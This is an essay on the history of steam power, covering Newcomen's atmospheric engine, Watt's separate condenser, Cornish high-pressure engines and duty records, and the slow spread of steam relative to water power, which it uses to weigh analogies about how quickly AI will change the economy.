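# The pace of industrial-era technology and what it implies for AI

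## What the pace of a technology means, and how a steam engine works

The Industrial Revolution is the period, conventionally dated from about 1760 to 1830, when Britain began to replace hand tools, animals, wind and water with machinery and coal. The steam engine is its best-known machine. People who argue about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world cite both the period and the machine but draw opposite conclusions.

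Some cite the steam engine as a reason to expect AI to bring change slowly. An essay by Roots of Progress (2024), a newsletter on the history of technology, notes that farmers still ploughed with horses two hundred years after the first practical steam engine, and guesses that the transition to AI will take decades. The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks it could take a century. Others cite the history of economic growth as a reason to expect upheaval. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, sets out their argument before disputing it. Output per head in the UK grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652, and its growth rate had risen to about 1% a year by 1850. They argue that because growth has sped up roughly fifteenfold before, nobody should be too sure that it cannot do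 something similar again.

Both camps may be right about the history. Income doubles in about a thousand years if it grows 0.07% a year, and in about seventy if it grows 1%. That change looks sudden on a chart that begins in 1252, but seventy years is a lifetime. Rinehart (2026) points out in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* that even in the strongest years, Britain's total output rose by only 2.3% a year, about the American rate since 2000.

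### Four meanings of pace

The word "pace" runs together at least four quantities, and for steam they come out decades apart.

One relevant date is when the first working device was built. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine near Dudley, in the English Midlands, in 1712, according to the Science Museum Group's *Newcomen Atmospheric Engine*. The engine pumped water out of a mine.

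The rate at which performance improves is a separate matter. The economic historian Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives the coal that engines burned for each horsepower: about 30 pounds an hour before James Watt's improvements, and about 2 pounds in the early twentieth century. (The paper prints the unit as "per year", which is a slip.)

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users after it first works. In Britain, steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, 118 years after the Dudley engine.

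The effect on national output comes last. Crafts estimates that steam's contribution to growth in output per worker was largest between 1850 and 1870, at least twenty years after the conventional end of the Industrial Revolution.

These lags also depend on the starting point. Crafts counts about 80 years from Watt's engine, patented in 1769, to steam's main effect on productivity, but counting from Newcomen's engine makes the lag closer to 140. Similarly, Lambert describes an AI revolution less than five years old, but counting from the first artificial neural networks, which date from the 1950s, makes it about seventy. Anyone comparing steam with AI should state which event they count as the start of each.

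A worse device can stay in use long after a better one exists. In 1811, more than forty years after Watt's patent, the Caprington colliery in Ayrshire ordered a new engine of Newcomen's type. It pumped for ninety years, until electric pumps replaced it in 1901. National Museums Scotland's *The Newcomen engine and its role in Britain's industrial revolution* suggests that the engine's waste of coal mattered less because the colliery had plenty of it. Over those ninety years, the best engines in Britain improved steadily, while the Caprington engine got a few new boilers and a new beam.

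A steam engine's performance has several measures, including fuel use, weight and the force on each square inch of piston. These improved at different times because different inventions changed them. To see why, it helps to know how the engines worked.

### The atmospheric engine

Engineers call Newcomen's design an atmospheric engine because air pressure drives it. A piston moves inside an upright cylinder with an open top. Chains join the piston to one end of a rocking beam, and heavy pump rods hang from the other end down the mine shaft.

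Each stroke begins with the piston rising while steam from the boiler fills the space beneath it. The steam is at barely more than atmospheric pressure, so the weight of the pump rods does most of the lifting. Cold water then sprays into the cylinder and turns the steam back into water. Water expands about 1,500 times when it becomes steam, according to National Museums Scotland, so the condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum. The atmosphere presses on the open top of the piston with almost nothing below to resist it. The piston moves down, tipping the beam and raising the rods with their load of water.

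The force on the piston is the difference in pressure between its two sides, multiplied by its area:

F = (p_air − p_cylinder) × A

Air at sea level presses on each square inch with about 14.7 pounds of force. The pressure inside the cylinder cannot fall below zero, so no atmospheric engine can push its piston with more than 14.7 pounds per square inch, however good its vacuum. A builder who wanted a stronger stroke had to make the piston wider, which is a large part of why the engines were so big. The one from Caprington is 9.5 metres high and weighs 20 tonnes.

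The design suited the parts Newcomen could buy. Cannon founders cast the cylinders, and the boilers were little more than large kettles. The Science Museum Group stresses that the cylinder could not burst, because the pressure was always greater outside it.

### What a separate condenser saves

The spray of cold water is meant to cool the steam, but it also cools the iron cylinder. On the next stroke, fresh steam is wasted condensing on the cold walls until they are hot again.

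Watt, then an instrument maker at Glasgow's college, met this fault in an exaggerated form. In 1763 a professor asked him to repair a model engine with a cylinder two inches across, which ran for a few strokes and then stopped. As *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) recounts, Watt found that every stroke used several times the cylinder's own volume of steam, more than the little boiler could supply. The model's walls were far thicker for its width than a full-size engine's, so it had more metal to reheat for its size. Watt also found that condensing steam could heat about six times its own weight of water to boiling. Steam holds so much heat that condensing it takes a lot of cold water.

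To avoid wasting steam on cold cylinder walls, Watt tried injecting only enough water to condense the steam, so that the walls would stay hot. The engine became too weak to be useful. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure on it is low, and he reasoned that the hot walls were boiling some of the condensed water back into vapour. This raised p_cylinder in the formula above and so reduced the engine's force.

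In 1765, Watt solved this problem by condensing the steam in a separate vessel that stays cold. Steam flows into it from the cylinder through a valve and condenses there, so the pressure in the cylinder drops while the cylinder itself stays hot. Watt's 1769 patent, reproduced in *All About Engines*, required the cylinder to be "kept as hot as the steam that enters it". This saved the fuel that had been used to reheat the iron cylinder on every stroke. The Science Museum's *James Watt and the separate condenser* puts the saving at two-thirds of the coal.

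Watt's engine was not much smaller than earlier ones, because it still depended on a vacuum on one side of the piston, and the steam on the other side was only 3 or 4 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. Owners far from a coalfield could now afford to run a steam engine, but it was still too large to be practical on a vehicle.

### What high-pressure steam changes

Steam well above atmospheric pressure can push a piston with more force than the atmosphere can. The steam drives the piston directly and then escapes into the open air. The Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick patented such engines with Andrew Vivian in 1802, and the Science Museum Group's *Trevithick's High Pressure Steam Engine and Boiler excluding flywheel* gives a working pressure of about 50 pounds per square inch for an example from a few years later. At that pressure, even with the atmosphere pushing back,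 each square inch of piston can deliver more than three times the force that the atmosphere could exert against a perfect vacuum.

A much smaller cylinder therefore does the same work. The engine also needed no condenser, and so no good supply of cooling water, according to Grace's Guide, an online reference work on British industrial history. Trevithick reasoned that such an engine could carry its own weight and a carriage as well, and this is how railway locomotives became practical. The drawbacks were that the exhaust steam went up the chimney instead of going back to feed the boiler, and that boilers now had to hold pressure from within, a danger Newcomen's design had avoided. Crafts notes that high-pressure engines were not reliable until boilers had improved greatly.

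High pressure also made expansive working worthwhile. In this technique, the engine admits steam for only part of the stroke, then shuts the valve and lets the trapped steam keep pushing as it expands, which gets more work from the same steam. Watt had patented the idea, but according to Grace's Guide, expansion was as likely to lose power as to gain it at the pressures then in use. Trevithick's early engines did not use it either. So high pressure made engines compact almost at once, but much of the fuel saving came later, and historians would date the breakthrough earlier if they graphed engine weight than if they graphed coal use.

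### General-purpose technologies

Steam engines pumped water out of mines, then drove mills, then pulled trains. Economists call steam a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, is used in many sectors and prompts further inventions in them. Crafts uses a fuller definition from Richard Lipsey and colleagues, under which the technology must start with much room for improvement, come to be used widely and in varied ways, and have many complementarities, meaning other goods and techniques that become more valuable, or have to change, because of it. Steam, electricity and information technology are the standard examples. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) says AI is probably one too.

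The label is less useful for predicting speed than people sometimes assume. It gives a reason to expect some lag, since a technology that starts out crude and needs other things to change around it seldom pays off in full at once. Kishtainy expects AI's full effect to take time, but also notes that information technology raised productivity with a speed and force that early steam never had. If two members of the class differ that much, we can't tell from membership alone whether to expect a lag of eight years or eighty.

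### Local delay and aggregate delay

Arguments about pace are often about whether the loss of an inventor, an explosion or a patent delayed a technology. Delay, too, can mean two things. A local delay is how long one project, inventor or laboratory is set back. An aggregate delay is how much later the whole field or economy reaches a given level than it would have without the setback. Local delays are usually on record, but historians have to estimate aggregate delays, mainly by asking who else was close to the same advance, because no record shows when it would have happened without the setback.

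Watt's own engine shows how hard this can be. He had the idea of the condenser in 1765, but it took eleven years to reach practical use. According to an engineering page from Michigan State University, the main obstacle was that craftsmen could not make a large cylinder and piston fit closely enough to hold even a moderate vacuum. The other obstacle was money, which Watt got through a partnership with the manufacturer Matthew Boulton at about the time that the workmanship improved.

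If Boulton's money had arrived in 1766, Watt would still have needed a well-made cylinder, as would any rival with the same idea. The lack of a backer was a real setback for Watt, but it may not have delayed steam power as a whole by much, because the difficulty of making cylinders was also an obstacle for much of that period. Meanwhile, Newcomen engines were improving. In 1775 the engineer John Smeaton completed an improved one at a Cornish mine. According to *James Watt, Instrument Maker*, it gave more power than the two engines it replaced and burned roughly 60% as much coal.

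An aggregate delay can therefore be much shorter than the local delay that caused it, and it is zero if somebody else reaches the same point just as soon as the delayed project would have. It can be as long as the local delay if nobody else is close, or longer if other people were waiting to build on the missing piece. We therefore can't infer the aggregate delay just from knowing that a project lost eleven years.

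### What an argument from analogy needs

To reason from steam to AI is to argue by analogy, inferring that because two things are alike in some known respects, a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. Counting the likenesses doesn't show how strong such an argument is, because they may be irrelevant to the further feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too, since the shared logical properties have nothing to do with why swans flock.

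The two cases must be alike in the features that produced the result. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that, in the known case, the shared features be causally connected to the feature being inferred in the new one. Paul Bartha's more recent account is looser. It requires a clear connection of some kind in the known case, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new one.

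For steam, the first condition means asking why the engine spread slowly. This was partly because early engines burned too much coal to pay except where coal was cheap, and were too heavy to move. Roots of Progress adds that factories had to reorganise around new sources of power, and gives electric motors as the clearest case. The second condition means asking whether AI faces the same obstacles, or others that would hold it back as much. Weight is plainly not an obstacle for AI, but the need to reorganise may well be. Pointing out that steam was slow and that AI is also a general-purpose technology leaves both questions unanswered. The same is true of arguing that AI can make growth accelerate again because it accelerated once, until someone explains what caused the first acceleration and whether AI could do the same thing.

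Hesse's condition is arguably too strict, since a strong pattern can provide some evidence before anyone has explained it. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted a thirteenth, that metal points would attract it, without knowing how the properties were connected. A run of slow technologies might similarly be evidence about the next one, though Franklin still called for an experiment to test his prediction.

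A stronger conclusion also needs a closer analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that show an idea is worth taking seriously from those that make it likely to some degree. The growth argument, as Clancy reports it, is of the first kind: a large acceleration has happened before, so people should be humble about ruling out another. A forecast that AI will take decades, or a century, is a stronger claim because it estimates a length of time, so it needs a closer match between the causes that slowed steam and the causes now at work.

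## How the steam engine improved, 1712 to 1900

How fast steam power could spread depended partly on how fast engineers cut the engines' use of coal. They kept good records of it because coal was the largest running cost of most pumping engines. They usually measured efficiency by duty, the number of pounds of water an engine raised one foot per bushel of coal. As with a car's miles per gallon, a higher figure means a more efficient engine.

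### A fifteenfold saving in coal

Engines burned 30 pounds of coal for each horsepower before Watt, and the very high-pressure engines of the early twentieth century burned 2. Crafts gives two figures in between: 12.5 pounds for Watt's engine and 5 for the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. The records of duty confirm that these figures are per horsepower-hour, meaning one horsepower kept up for an hour.

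One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, or 1.98 million an hour. A bushel of Newcastle coal weighed 84 pounds. So an engine with a duty of n million burned

84 × 1.98 / n ≈ 166/n pounds of coal per horsepower-hour.

Nuvolari's *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (2004) rounds this to 170/n for coal of average quality and gives the average duty of Newcomen engines in 1769 as 5.59 million. That comes to about 30 pounds per horsepower per hour, which matches Crafts's figure. The mid-century figure is also consistent with *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), which reports that a typical ocean steamship of the 1860s burned five pounds per horsepower per hour.

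Coal use per horsepower-hour fell from 30 pounds to 2, a fifteenfold improvement. Measured from 1760, when Crafts's cost estimates begin, to 1907, the date of one of his sources for the coal figures, it fell by an average of about 1.8% a year, which halves it every 38 years. Crafts remarks that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

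The rate of improvement varied widely around the average. Each of the three steps in Crafts's series cut coal use by a factor of about 2.5. The first came with a single invention, Watt's condenser, while the second took about seventy years and the third more than fifty.

### From Papin's tube to Smeaton's tests

In 1690 Denis Papin, a French Huguenot scientist, described an upright tube with a piston in it and a little water at the bottom. Heating the tube turned the water into steam, which pushed the piston up until a catch held it. When the tube cooled, the steam condensed, and once Papin released the catch the atmosphere drove the piston down with enough force to lift a weight. Each stroke required heating and cooling the whole tube, so the device had no practical use. The tube served as boiler, cylinder and condenser, and Nuvolari sees the engine's development up to Watt as the gradual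 transfer of these three functions to separate parts.

Thomas Savery's engine, patented in 1698, had a separate boiler but no piston. Steam filled an iron vessel and condensed when cold water was poured over the outside. The atmosphere then pushed water up a pipe into the vacuum, and fresh steam forced that water further up. The vacuum could raise water only 20 to 30 feet, and the steam could force it only about as far again because boilers of the time could not safely hold much pressure. This was too little for a deep mine. Savery engines still sold as small pumps because they were cheaper to install than Newcomen's.

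Newcomen's engine of 1712 could drain much deeper mines because its beam worked pump rods that builders could extend down the shaft, and because it didn't need a strong boiler. For the next half-century, most improvements were in size and materials. Iron cylinders began to replace brass ones in the early 1720s, which made engines cheaper and allowed wider pistons. The engines ran at only 10 to 12 strokes a minute, so doubling the power meant roughly doubling the piston's area.

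Even widening the cylinder was difficult, because a wider one needs a different boiler, valves and pipes. In 1728 Marten Triewald, who had built several engines in north-east England, put up one with a 36-inch cylinder at a Swedish mine. Its parts were badly matched and it kept breaking down. The mine dismantled it in 1734, and the failure discouraged other Swedish mines from trying steam.

John Smeaton replaced this trial and error with measurement. He surveyed the engines around Newcastle in 1769, built an experimental engine at his house, and varied one part at a time. He used the results to draw up a table of the best proportions for each size of engine. The engine he built in 1772 reached a duty of 9.45 million, about 70% above the 1769 average, without using any new principle. But it still heated and cooled its cylinder at every stroke, which changing the proportions could not prevent.

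### Watt's condenser and rotary motion

Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, removed that waste. Smeaton was not satisfied that reports of the savings were accurate, so he tested two of Watt's engines himself in about 1778. According to William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), he found a duty of about 18 million at Birmingham and 18.5 million at Hull, and concluded that Watt's engines had double the duty of his own.

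This mattered most in Cornwall, where copper and tin mines were prone to flooding and coal had to come by sea from Wales. In about 1740 the county had only one steam engine, according to a resident whom Pole considers reliable. In 1778 a committee tested two Newcomen-type engines at the Poldice mine, and Pole gives the result as about 7 million. A mine that replaced such an engine with one of Watt's could therefore cut its coal use by about 60%. Boulton and Watt charged a third of the saving and reportedly received nearly £180,000 from the county. If they collected their full third, their engines saved about £540,000 worth of coal.

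Newcomen engines were poorly suited to driving mills because they pulled in only one direction, and unevenly. Mill owners who wanted steam power mostly used an engine to pump water back up to a waterwheel. Boulton pressed Watt to build an engine that could drive mills directly, warning him that "there is no other Cornwall to be found". Smeaton doubted that a rocking beam could ever turn machinery as smoothly as falling water. *The Steam Revolution*, an essay on Watt's rotary engine, explains that cotton spinners needed smooth rotation because any change of speed made the thread uneven in thickness.

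In the early 1780s Watt and his mechanics found a way to make the engine turn a shaft. James Pickard had patented the use of a crank, so Watt's employee William Murdoch devised a substitute in which one cogwheel travels around another. Watt also let steam push the piston in both directions, which roughly doubled the power of a given cylinder. The piston now had to push the beam as well as pull it, so he designed a rigid linkage to replace the chain that had connected them. Finally, he added a governor, a pair of spinning weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. By 1800 Boulton and Watt had built 496 engines, and Nuvolari reports that 62% of them were rotary.

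The duty figures don't reflect the engine's ability to turn a shaft, because turning a shaft does not save coal. Fuel use alone therefore shows little progress in the 1780s, the decade in which the engine became useful to factories.

### High-pressure steam in Cornwall

Trevithick's first high-pressure engines, from about 1800, were cheap and compact, but they burned about 25% more coal than Watt's, as Nuvolari notes in *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*. To save fuel, an engine had to combine high pressure with a condenser and expansive working (shutting the steam valve partway through the stroke).

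Steam can do much more work by expanding in the cylinder after the valve shuts. Suppose the valve shuts after a tenth of the stroke, and the pressure then falls in inverse proportion to the steam's volume. Over the whole stroke, the same steam does 1 + ln(10), or about 3.3, times the work it did before the valve shut. The actual gain is smaller because some steam condenses on the cylinder walls and vapour left in the condenser pushes back on the piston.

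Steam must start at high pressure for expansion to be useful, because the expanded steam still has to overcome friction and the back-pressure from an imperfect vacuum. Watt's steam was at about 18 pounds per square inch, measured from a perfect vacuum. After expanding tenfold, it would have been below 2, too weak to do much. Cornish engines later used steam at about 40 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, or 55 measured from a vacuum, which would still be at 5.5 after the same expansion.

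Trevithick supplied the missing parts in 1811 and 1812. His "Cornish" boiler was a long cylinder with the fire in a tube running through the water, so it withstood higher pressure and lost less heat than older boilers. At the Wheal Prosper mine he built an engine much like Watt's pumping engine but driven by high-pressure steam with an early cut-off. A quick power stroke raised a heavy pump rod, which then sank slowly and pushed the water up. This uneven cycle suited expansion very well, and a pump could tolerate it.

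Arthur Woolf, Trevithick's main rival in Cornwall, built engines in which steam expanded first in a small cylinder and then in a larger one, an arrangement called compounding. His engines did well when new but needed careful upkeep, and their efficiency tended to fall. In 1825 the Wheal Alfred mine tested his design alongside Trevithick's. Each reached about 42 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal, and since Woolf's engines cost more to build and maintain, Cornish mines gave up his design.

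### Lean's Engine Reporter

Cornish engineers shared their results to an unusual degree. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, mine owners, relieved to stop paying royalties, let their engines deteriorate. In 1811 a group of mine managers began a monthly report on the county's engines and appointed one of their own, Joel Lean, to compile it. *Lean's Engine Reporter* listed each engine's dimensions, load, number of strokes, coal consumption and duty. The managers wanted to spread the best methods quickly and to make engineers compete. The report covered about 20 engines at first and about 60 by 1836.

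The economist Robert Allen calls this kind of arrangement collective invention, in which rival firms openly share designs and results and build on each other's work. In *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, Nuvolari (2001) explains why it suited Cornwall. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the county. Engineers worked for one mine after another and did not manufacture the engines themselves, so a published record of high duty was their best advertisement. They also had no theory to design by, which made other people's results especially valuable.

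Trevithick did not patent the Wheal Prosper engine, and others copied it freely. Nuvolari lists only 14 patents by Cornish engineers among the 873 that Britain granted for steam engines between 1750 and 1852, and six of the 14 date from after the *Reporter* began. The mine investor John Taylor wrote in 1830 that he and his fellow investors did not favor any one engineer: "we avail ourselves of the assistance of many".

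It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from sharing. Nuvolari credits the *Reporter* with a marked acceleration, and the timing fits. But Trevithick and Woolf introduced their high-pressure engines at almost the same time, so the effect of publishing results cannot be separated in the figures from the effect of much better engines. Some of the early gain was recovery from neglect. In 1827 Lean's son John recalled that three pumping engines at the Dolcoath mine had managed only 13, 8 and 8 million in 1811, well below what Watt's engines had achieved in the 1790s. By 1827 they were doing between about 30 and 45 million. The mine's coal bill fell from £11,180 in 1811 to £4,593 in 1823, although it was running more engines and coal was only slightly cheaper.

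The historian Bridget Howard questions the figures. She suspects that John's brother Thomas favoured Woolf's engines, and that the brothers began publishing separate reports in September 1827 for this reason. Nuvolari checked the engines in John's report and found no major change in their duty after the split. This is weak evidence against Howard, because Woolf's best engine stayed in Thomas's report. Committees of independent experts often tested disputed engines in public, and Woolf's rivals used the published figures in their own writing, which is better evidence that the figures are reliable. Individual records may be inflated, but a rise this large is unlikely to have been invented.

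### Stagnation, bursts and diminishing returns

The table puts the main duty figures together. The last column uses the 84-pound bushel outside Cornwall and the local 94-pound bushel within it.

| Date | Engines | Duty (millions) | Coal per horsepower-hour (pounds, approximate) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Newcomen engines, average | 5.6 | 30 | Nuvolari |
| 1772 | Smeaton's improved engine | 9.5 | 18 | Nuvolari |
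| 1778 | Two Watt engines | 18–18.5 | 9 | Pole |
| 1793 | 17 Watt engines in Cornwall, average | 19.6 | 9.5 | Pole |
| 1821 | Cornish engines, average | 28 | 6.6 | Nuvolari |
| 1821 | Best Cornish engines | 47 | 4 | Nuvolari |
| Late 1820s | Best Cornish engines | Over 80 | Under 2.3 | Nuvolari |
| 1844 | Cornish engines, average | Over 50 | Under 3.7 | Nuvolari |
| 1844 | Best Cornish engines | Over 100 | Under 1.9 | Nuvolari |

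Duty barely rose in the 1780s and 1790s. According to Pole, a committee that measured 23 engines in 1798 found a considerably lower average than in 1793. Sources disagree about the best engines of the period. Watt calculated that expansive working would raise duty to 26 million, but one of the Leans, quoted by Grace's Guide, found no record of an engine achieving this. Nuvolari, however, cites figures of 32 and 35 million for two engines in 1792. Watt's patent restricted what other engineers could build, which may be one reason for the stagnation.

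Duty then improved in three bursts between 1811 and 1846. High-pressure engines raised the best duty above 40 million in the 1810s. In 1827 Samuel Grose insulated an engine's hot parts more thoroughly and passed 60 million, and soon afterwards 80 million. Further refinements raised the best duty above 100 million by 1844. From 1821 to 1844 the average engine improved by at least 2.5% a year and the best by more than 3%, compared with a long-run rate of just under 2%. Pole thought the changes had been so gradual that it was difficult to say exactly who made each one, when or how.

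After the 1840s, average duty in Cornwall slowly declined and then levelled off. The design was giving diminishing returns, and mines were getting deeper and harder to drain. Engineers also had fewer chances to try changes, because they did so mainly when building new engines, and mines ordered fewer of these as the copper industry shrank from the 1850s.

The best Cornish engines of 1844 therefore already burned as little coal per horsepower-hour as Crafts's engines of the early twentieth century. They were exceptional machines doing the job that suited them best, so they don't show what engines in mills or ships could have achieved at the time. But they suggest that much of the later gain in Crafts's series came from engines in other uses reaching the efficiency that pumping engines had already achieved.

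### Practice ahead of theory

Cornish engineers achieved all this while the accepted theory of heat implied that it was impossible. In the early nineteenth century most scientists thought heat was an indestructible fluid, called caloric, that flowed through an engine from boiler to condenser as water flows over a waterwheel, and came out undiminished. Measurements by George Lee, a cotton manufacturer at Salford, seemed to support this view. He compared the heat that left the boiler of his Watt engine with the heat that reached the condenser, and found them nearly equal. The engine turned only about 2.5% of its heat into work, which was too little for Lee's methods to detect reliably.

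Engineers compared steam pressure to the height of a waterfall. A lot of water falling a short way can do as much work as a little falling a long way, so they saw no reason why high pressure should save fuel. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The reported duty of the best Cornish engines had by then been almost twice that for about ten years. Palmer said he did not doubt the Cornish engineers' sincerity, but thought their figures exceeded limits set by nature.

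The French engineer Sadi Carnot had published most of the answer in 1824. He showed that what matters is the fall in temperature between the boiler and the condenser. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

(T_hot − T_cold) / T_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at 40 pounds above atmospheric pressure is at about 414 kelvin. With a condenser at 313 kelvin (40°C), the limit is about 24%. By Nuvolari's conversion, Palmer's 44 million is an efficiency of only about 6.6%, and 100 million is 15%, so the Cornish figures broke no law of nature.

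Carnot's book went almost unnoticed until 1834 and was not fully appreciated until the late 1840s. It still treated heat as indestructible. James Joule's experiments in the 1840s showed that work can be turned into heat, and in 1850 Rudolf Clausius reconciled Joule's findings with Carnot's theory. William Rankine explained the new theory to engineers in his manual of 1859, after the duty of Cornish engines had peaked.

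Working without a theory did limit what engineers could learn from a trial. Compounding saves fuel because each cylinder goes through a smaller temperature range, so less steam condenses on its walls. The benefit appears only above about 60 or 70 pounds of pressure, and the highest the Leans ever recorded was 60. The result of the trial at Wheal Alfred was therefore correct for Cornwall in 1825, but nobody there had a theory from which to predict that it would change at higher pressures. Compounding became standard in ships after John Elder, a close associate of Rankine, introduced it there in the early 1850s.

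### Why Lancashire did not follow Cornwall

For decades most cotton mills in Lancashire kept using Watt's low-pressure engine. Their owners could have known about the high-pressure alternative. *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009) notes that its fuel savings were widely discussed straight away. *Steam-Engines in Cornwall*, an 1829 letter printed in The Spectator, gave the duty of several engines and predicted that readers would ask why engines elsewhere did not match them.

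The simplest explanation is that Lancashire had cheap coal. High-pressure engines cost more to buy, so they paid off only if they saved enough money on coal. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that in about 1835 a mill would gain by switching only if coal cost more than 12 shillings a ton, and coal in Lancashire had been cheaper than that since the early 1820s.

By 1841 this explanation no longer works. That year Benjamin Hick, an engine-builder in Bolton, offered a low-pressure engine that burned 14 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and a high-pressure compound engine that burned 5. Over a working year of 3,800 hours, the compound engine saved about 15 tons of coal per horsepower, and its higher price came to about 17 shillings per horsepower a year. It therefore paid for itself if coal cost more than a little over a shilling a ton. Even low-grade coal at a Staffordshire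 pit cost 2 shillings and 8 pence. Such a large fall in the break-even coal price within six years is suspicious. Von Tunzelmann probably overestimated the price of high-pressure boilers, so switching may have started to pay in about 1830.

Mills also needed smooth rotation, which the Cornish cycle could not provide. Hick's engine got around this by using two cylinders, but gave up some of the fuel saving. It burned 5 pounds when the average Cornish pumping engine burned less than 4, though this was still far better than 14. The design was available before the 1830s. A witness told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that Woolf's former partner, Humphrey Edwards, had already put up about 300 of Woolf's engines in France, where coal was generally more expensive.

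Many engineers did not believe the Cornish figures. Robert Armstrong, who wrote a book on boilers in 1839, called them "gross exaggerations" and put the true duty at about 30 million. The Manchester engineer William Fairbairn recalled in 1849 that he had spent years contending with manufacturers' fears and prejudices about high pressure. Some of the resistance came from fear of explosions.

London's waterworks help separate these explanations. They used engines for pumping, so they did not need smooth rotation, and they paid more for coal than Cornish mines did. Yet London did not get a Cornish engine until 1838, after the waterworks engineer Thomas Wicksteed had gone to Cornwall to study the engines there. Even then, the managers insisted on a penalty if the engine failed to average 90 million for a year. Disbelief, or at least caution, best explains London's delay. In Lancashire, cheap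 coal is probably enough to explain the choice until about 1830. After that, the need to redesign the engine and doubts about its performance explain the delay.

### Mill engines after 1840

The Cornish boiler's wide fire tube tended to collapse at around 50 pounds per square inch. In 1844 Fairbairn and a colleague patented the Lancashire boiler, which had two narrower tubes. A narrow tube resists crushing better than a wide one, and Nuvolari reports that the new boiler could hold up to 300 pounds per square inch. Crafts says that high pressure became economic in textile mills only with this boiler, although Hick's prices suggest that it was already economic a few years earlier. From 1845 owners could also add a small high-pressure cylinder to the beam of an old engine, a modification devised by John McNaught. This gave them more power and saved some coal without the expense of a new engine.

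The American engineer George Corliss dealt with the remaining conflict between steady speed and fuel economy. A governor of Watt's type slowed an engine by narrowing the steam passage, which wasted pressure. In the valve gear that Corliss patented in 1849, the governor instead changed when the valve shut. Steam entered at close to full pressure, and the engine took in only as much as its load required, then let it expand. A mill could run at an almost constant speed while its machines started and stopped, and still save fuel through expansion. Crafts dates the first Corliss engine in Britain to 1861 and reports that the highest steam pressure in textile mills rose from 60 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900.

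By 1904, piston engines had become enormous. *Steam Revolution* (2024), an essay on the turbine, describes the power house that New York's subway company was equipping that year. The company expected to need eleven engines, each weighing 720 tons including its generator. Steam turbines, in which steam spins a set of blades directly, were already overtaking piston engines while the power house was being built.

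## How long steam took to spread and to raise output

In 1800, a century after Thomas Savery patented his steam engine, watermills still supplied about 70% of the power used by British industry. The standard figures are estimates by the historian John Kanefsky, which Crafts reproduces. They cover only stationary engines, mostly in mines and factories, and leave out railways and ships.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Wind (horsepower) | Steam's share |
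|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

Steam power grew quickly throughout, doubling about every 14 years between 1760 and 1800 and about every 11 years between 1830 and 1870. But it started from so little that between 1760 and 1800 watermills added 50,000 horsepower and steam engines only 30,000. Water power kept growing for decades after steam caught up with it in 1830.

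Some of the recorded rise in steam power from 1800 to 1870 comes from a change of unit. The 1800 figure is in nominal horsepower, which engineers calculated from the size of the cylinder, while the 1870 figure is in indicated horsepower, which measures what the engine actually delivered. Even an old low-pressure engine delivered about one and a half times its nominal rating.

### Why water power lasted

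Mill owners stayed with water largely because it was cheap. A waterwheel burns no coal, and for a long time steam did not get cheaper. For a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, such as Manchester, Crafts puts the yearly cost of one steam horsepower at £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830, including fuel, labour, interest and depreciation. Cornish engineers made great progress in those years, but the mills did not use their engines. The cost then fell to £13.40 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

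The United States went through the same change about thirty years later. Steam became the cheaper source of power for manufacturers in most American locations only in the 1850s, and it overtook water in the 1860s.

*Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British "Cottonopolis"* (2024) combines a catalogue of more than 26,000 mill sites with climate data and factory records. It finds that water power was also abundant across most of Britain in the early nineteenth century, but not in Greater Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry. Cotton spinners there therefore had more reason to buy steam engines than manufacturers elsewhere. Even in 1870, according to Crafts, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power.

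### Coal prices and the location of engines

Early engines burned so much coal that the price of coal largely determined where they were worth building. Newcomen's engine was profitable only where fuel was almost free, as at a coal mine, or where the work was valuable enough to cover a large fuel bill, as at a Cornish copper mine (Bottomley 2024, *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*).

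The same pattern appears across counties. Among the 41 British counties with known coal prices, each extra shilling per ton was associated with about 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines built between 1775 and 1800, after allowing for differences in local industry. The price made no clear difference to the number of Watt engines, which burned much less coal. A cruder comparison divides all 84 counties into those where coal cost more than about 14 shillings a ton and those where it was cheaper. Counties with expensive coal had about six fewer Newcomen engines and three to four fewer Watt engines than similar counties with cheap coal.

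Part of this pattern could arise because coal was cheapest near coal mines, which needed pumps. The comparisons therefore also account for how much coal each county produced. The main exception is Cornwall, where coal was expensive and mines were prone to flooding.

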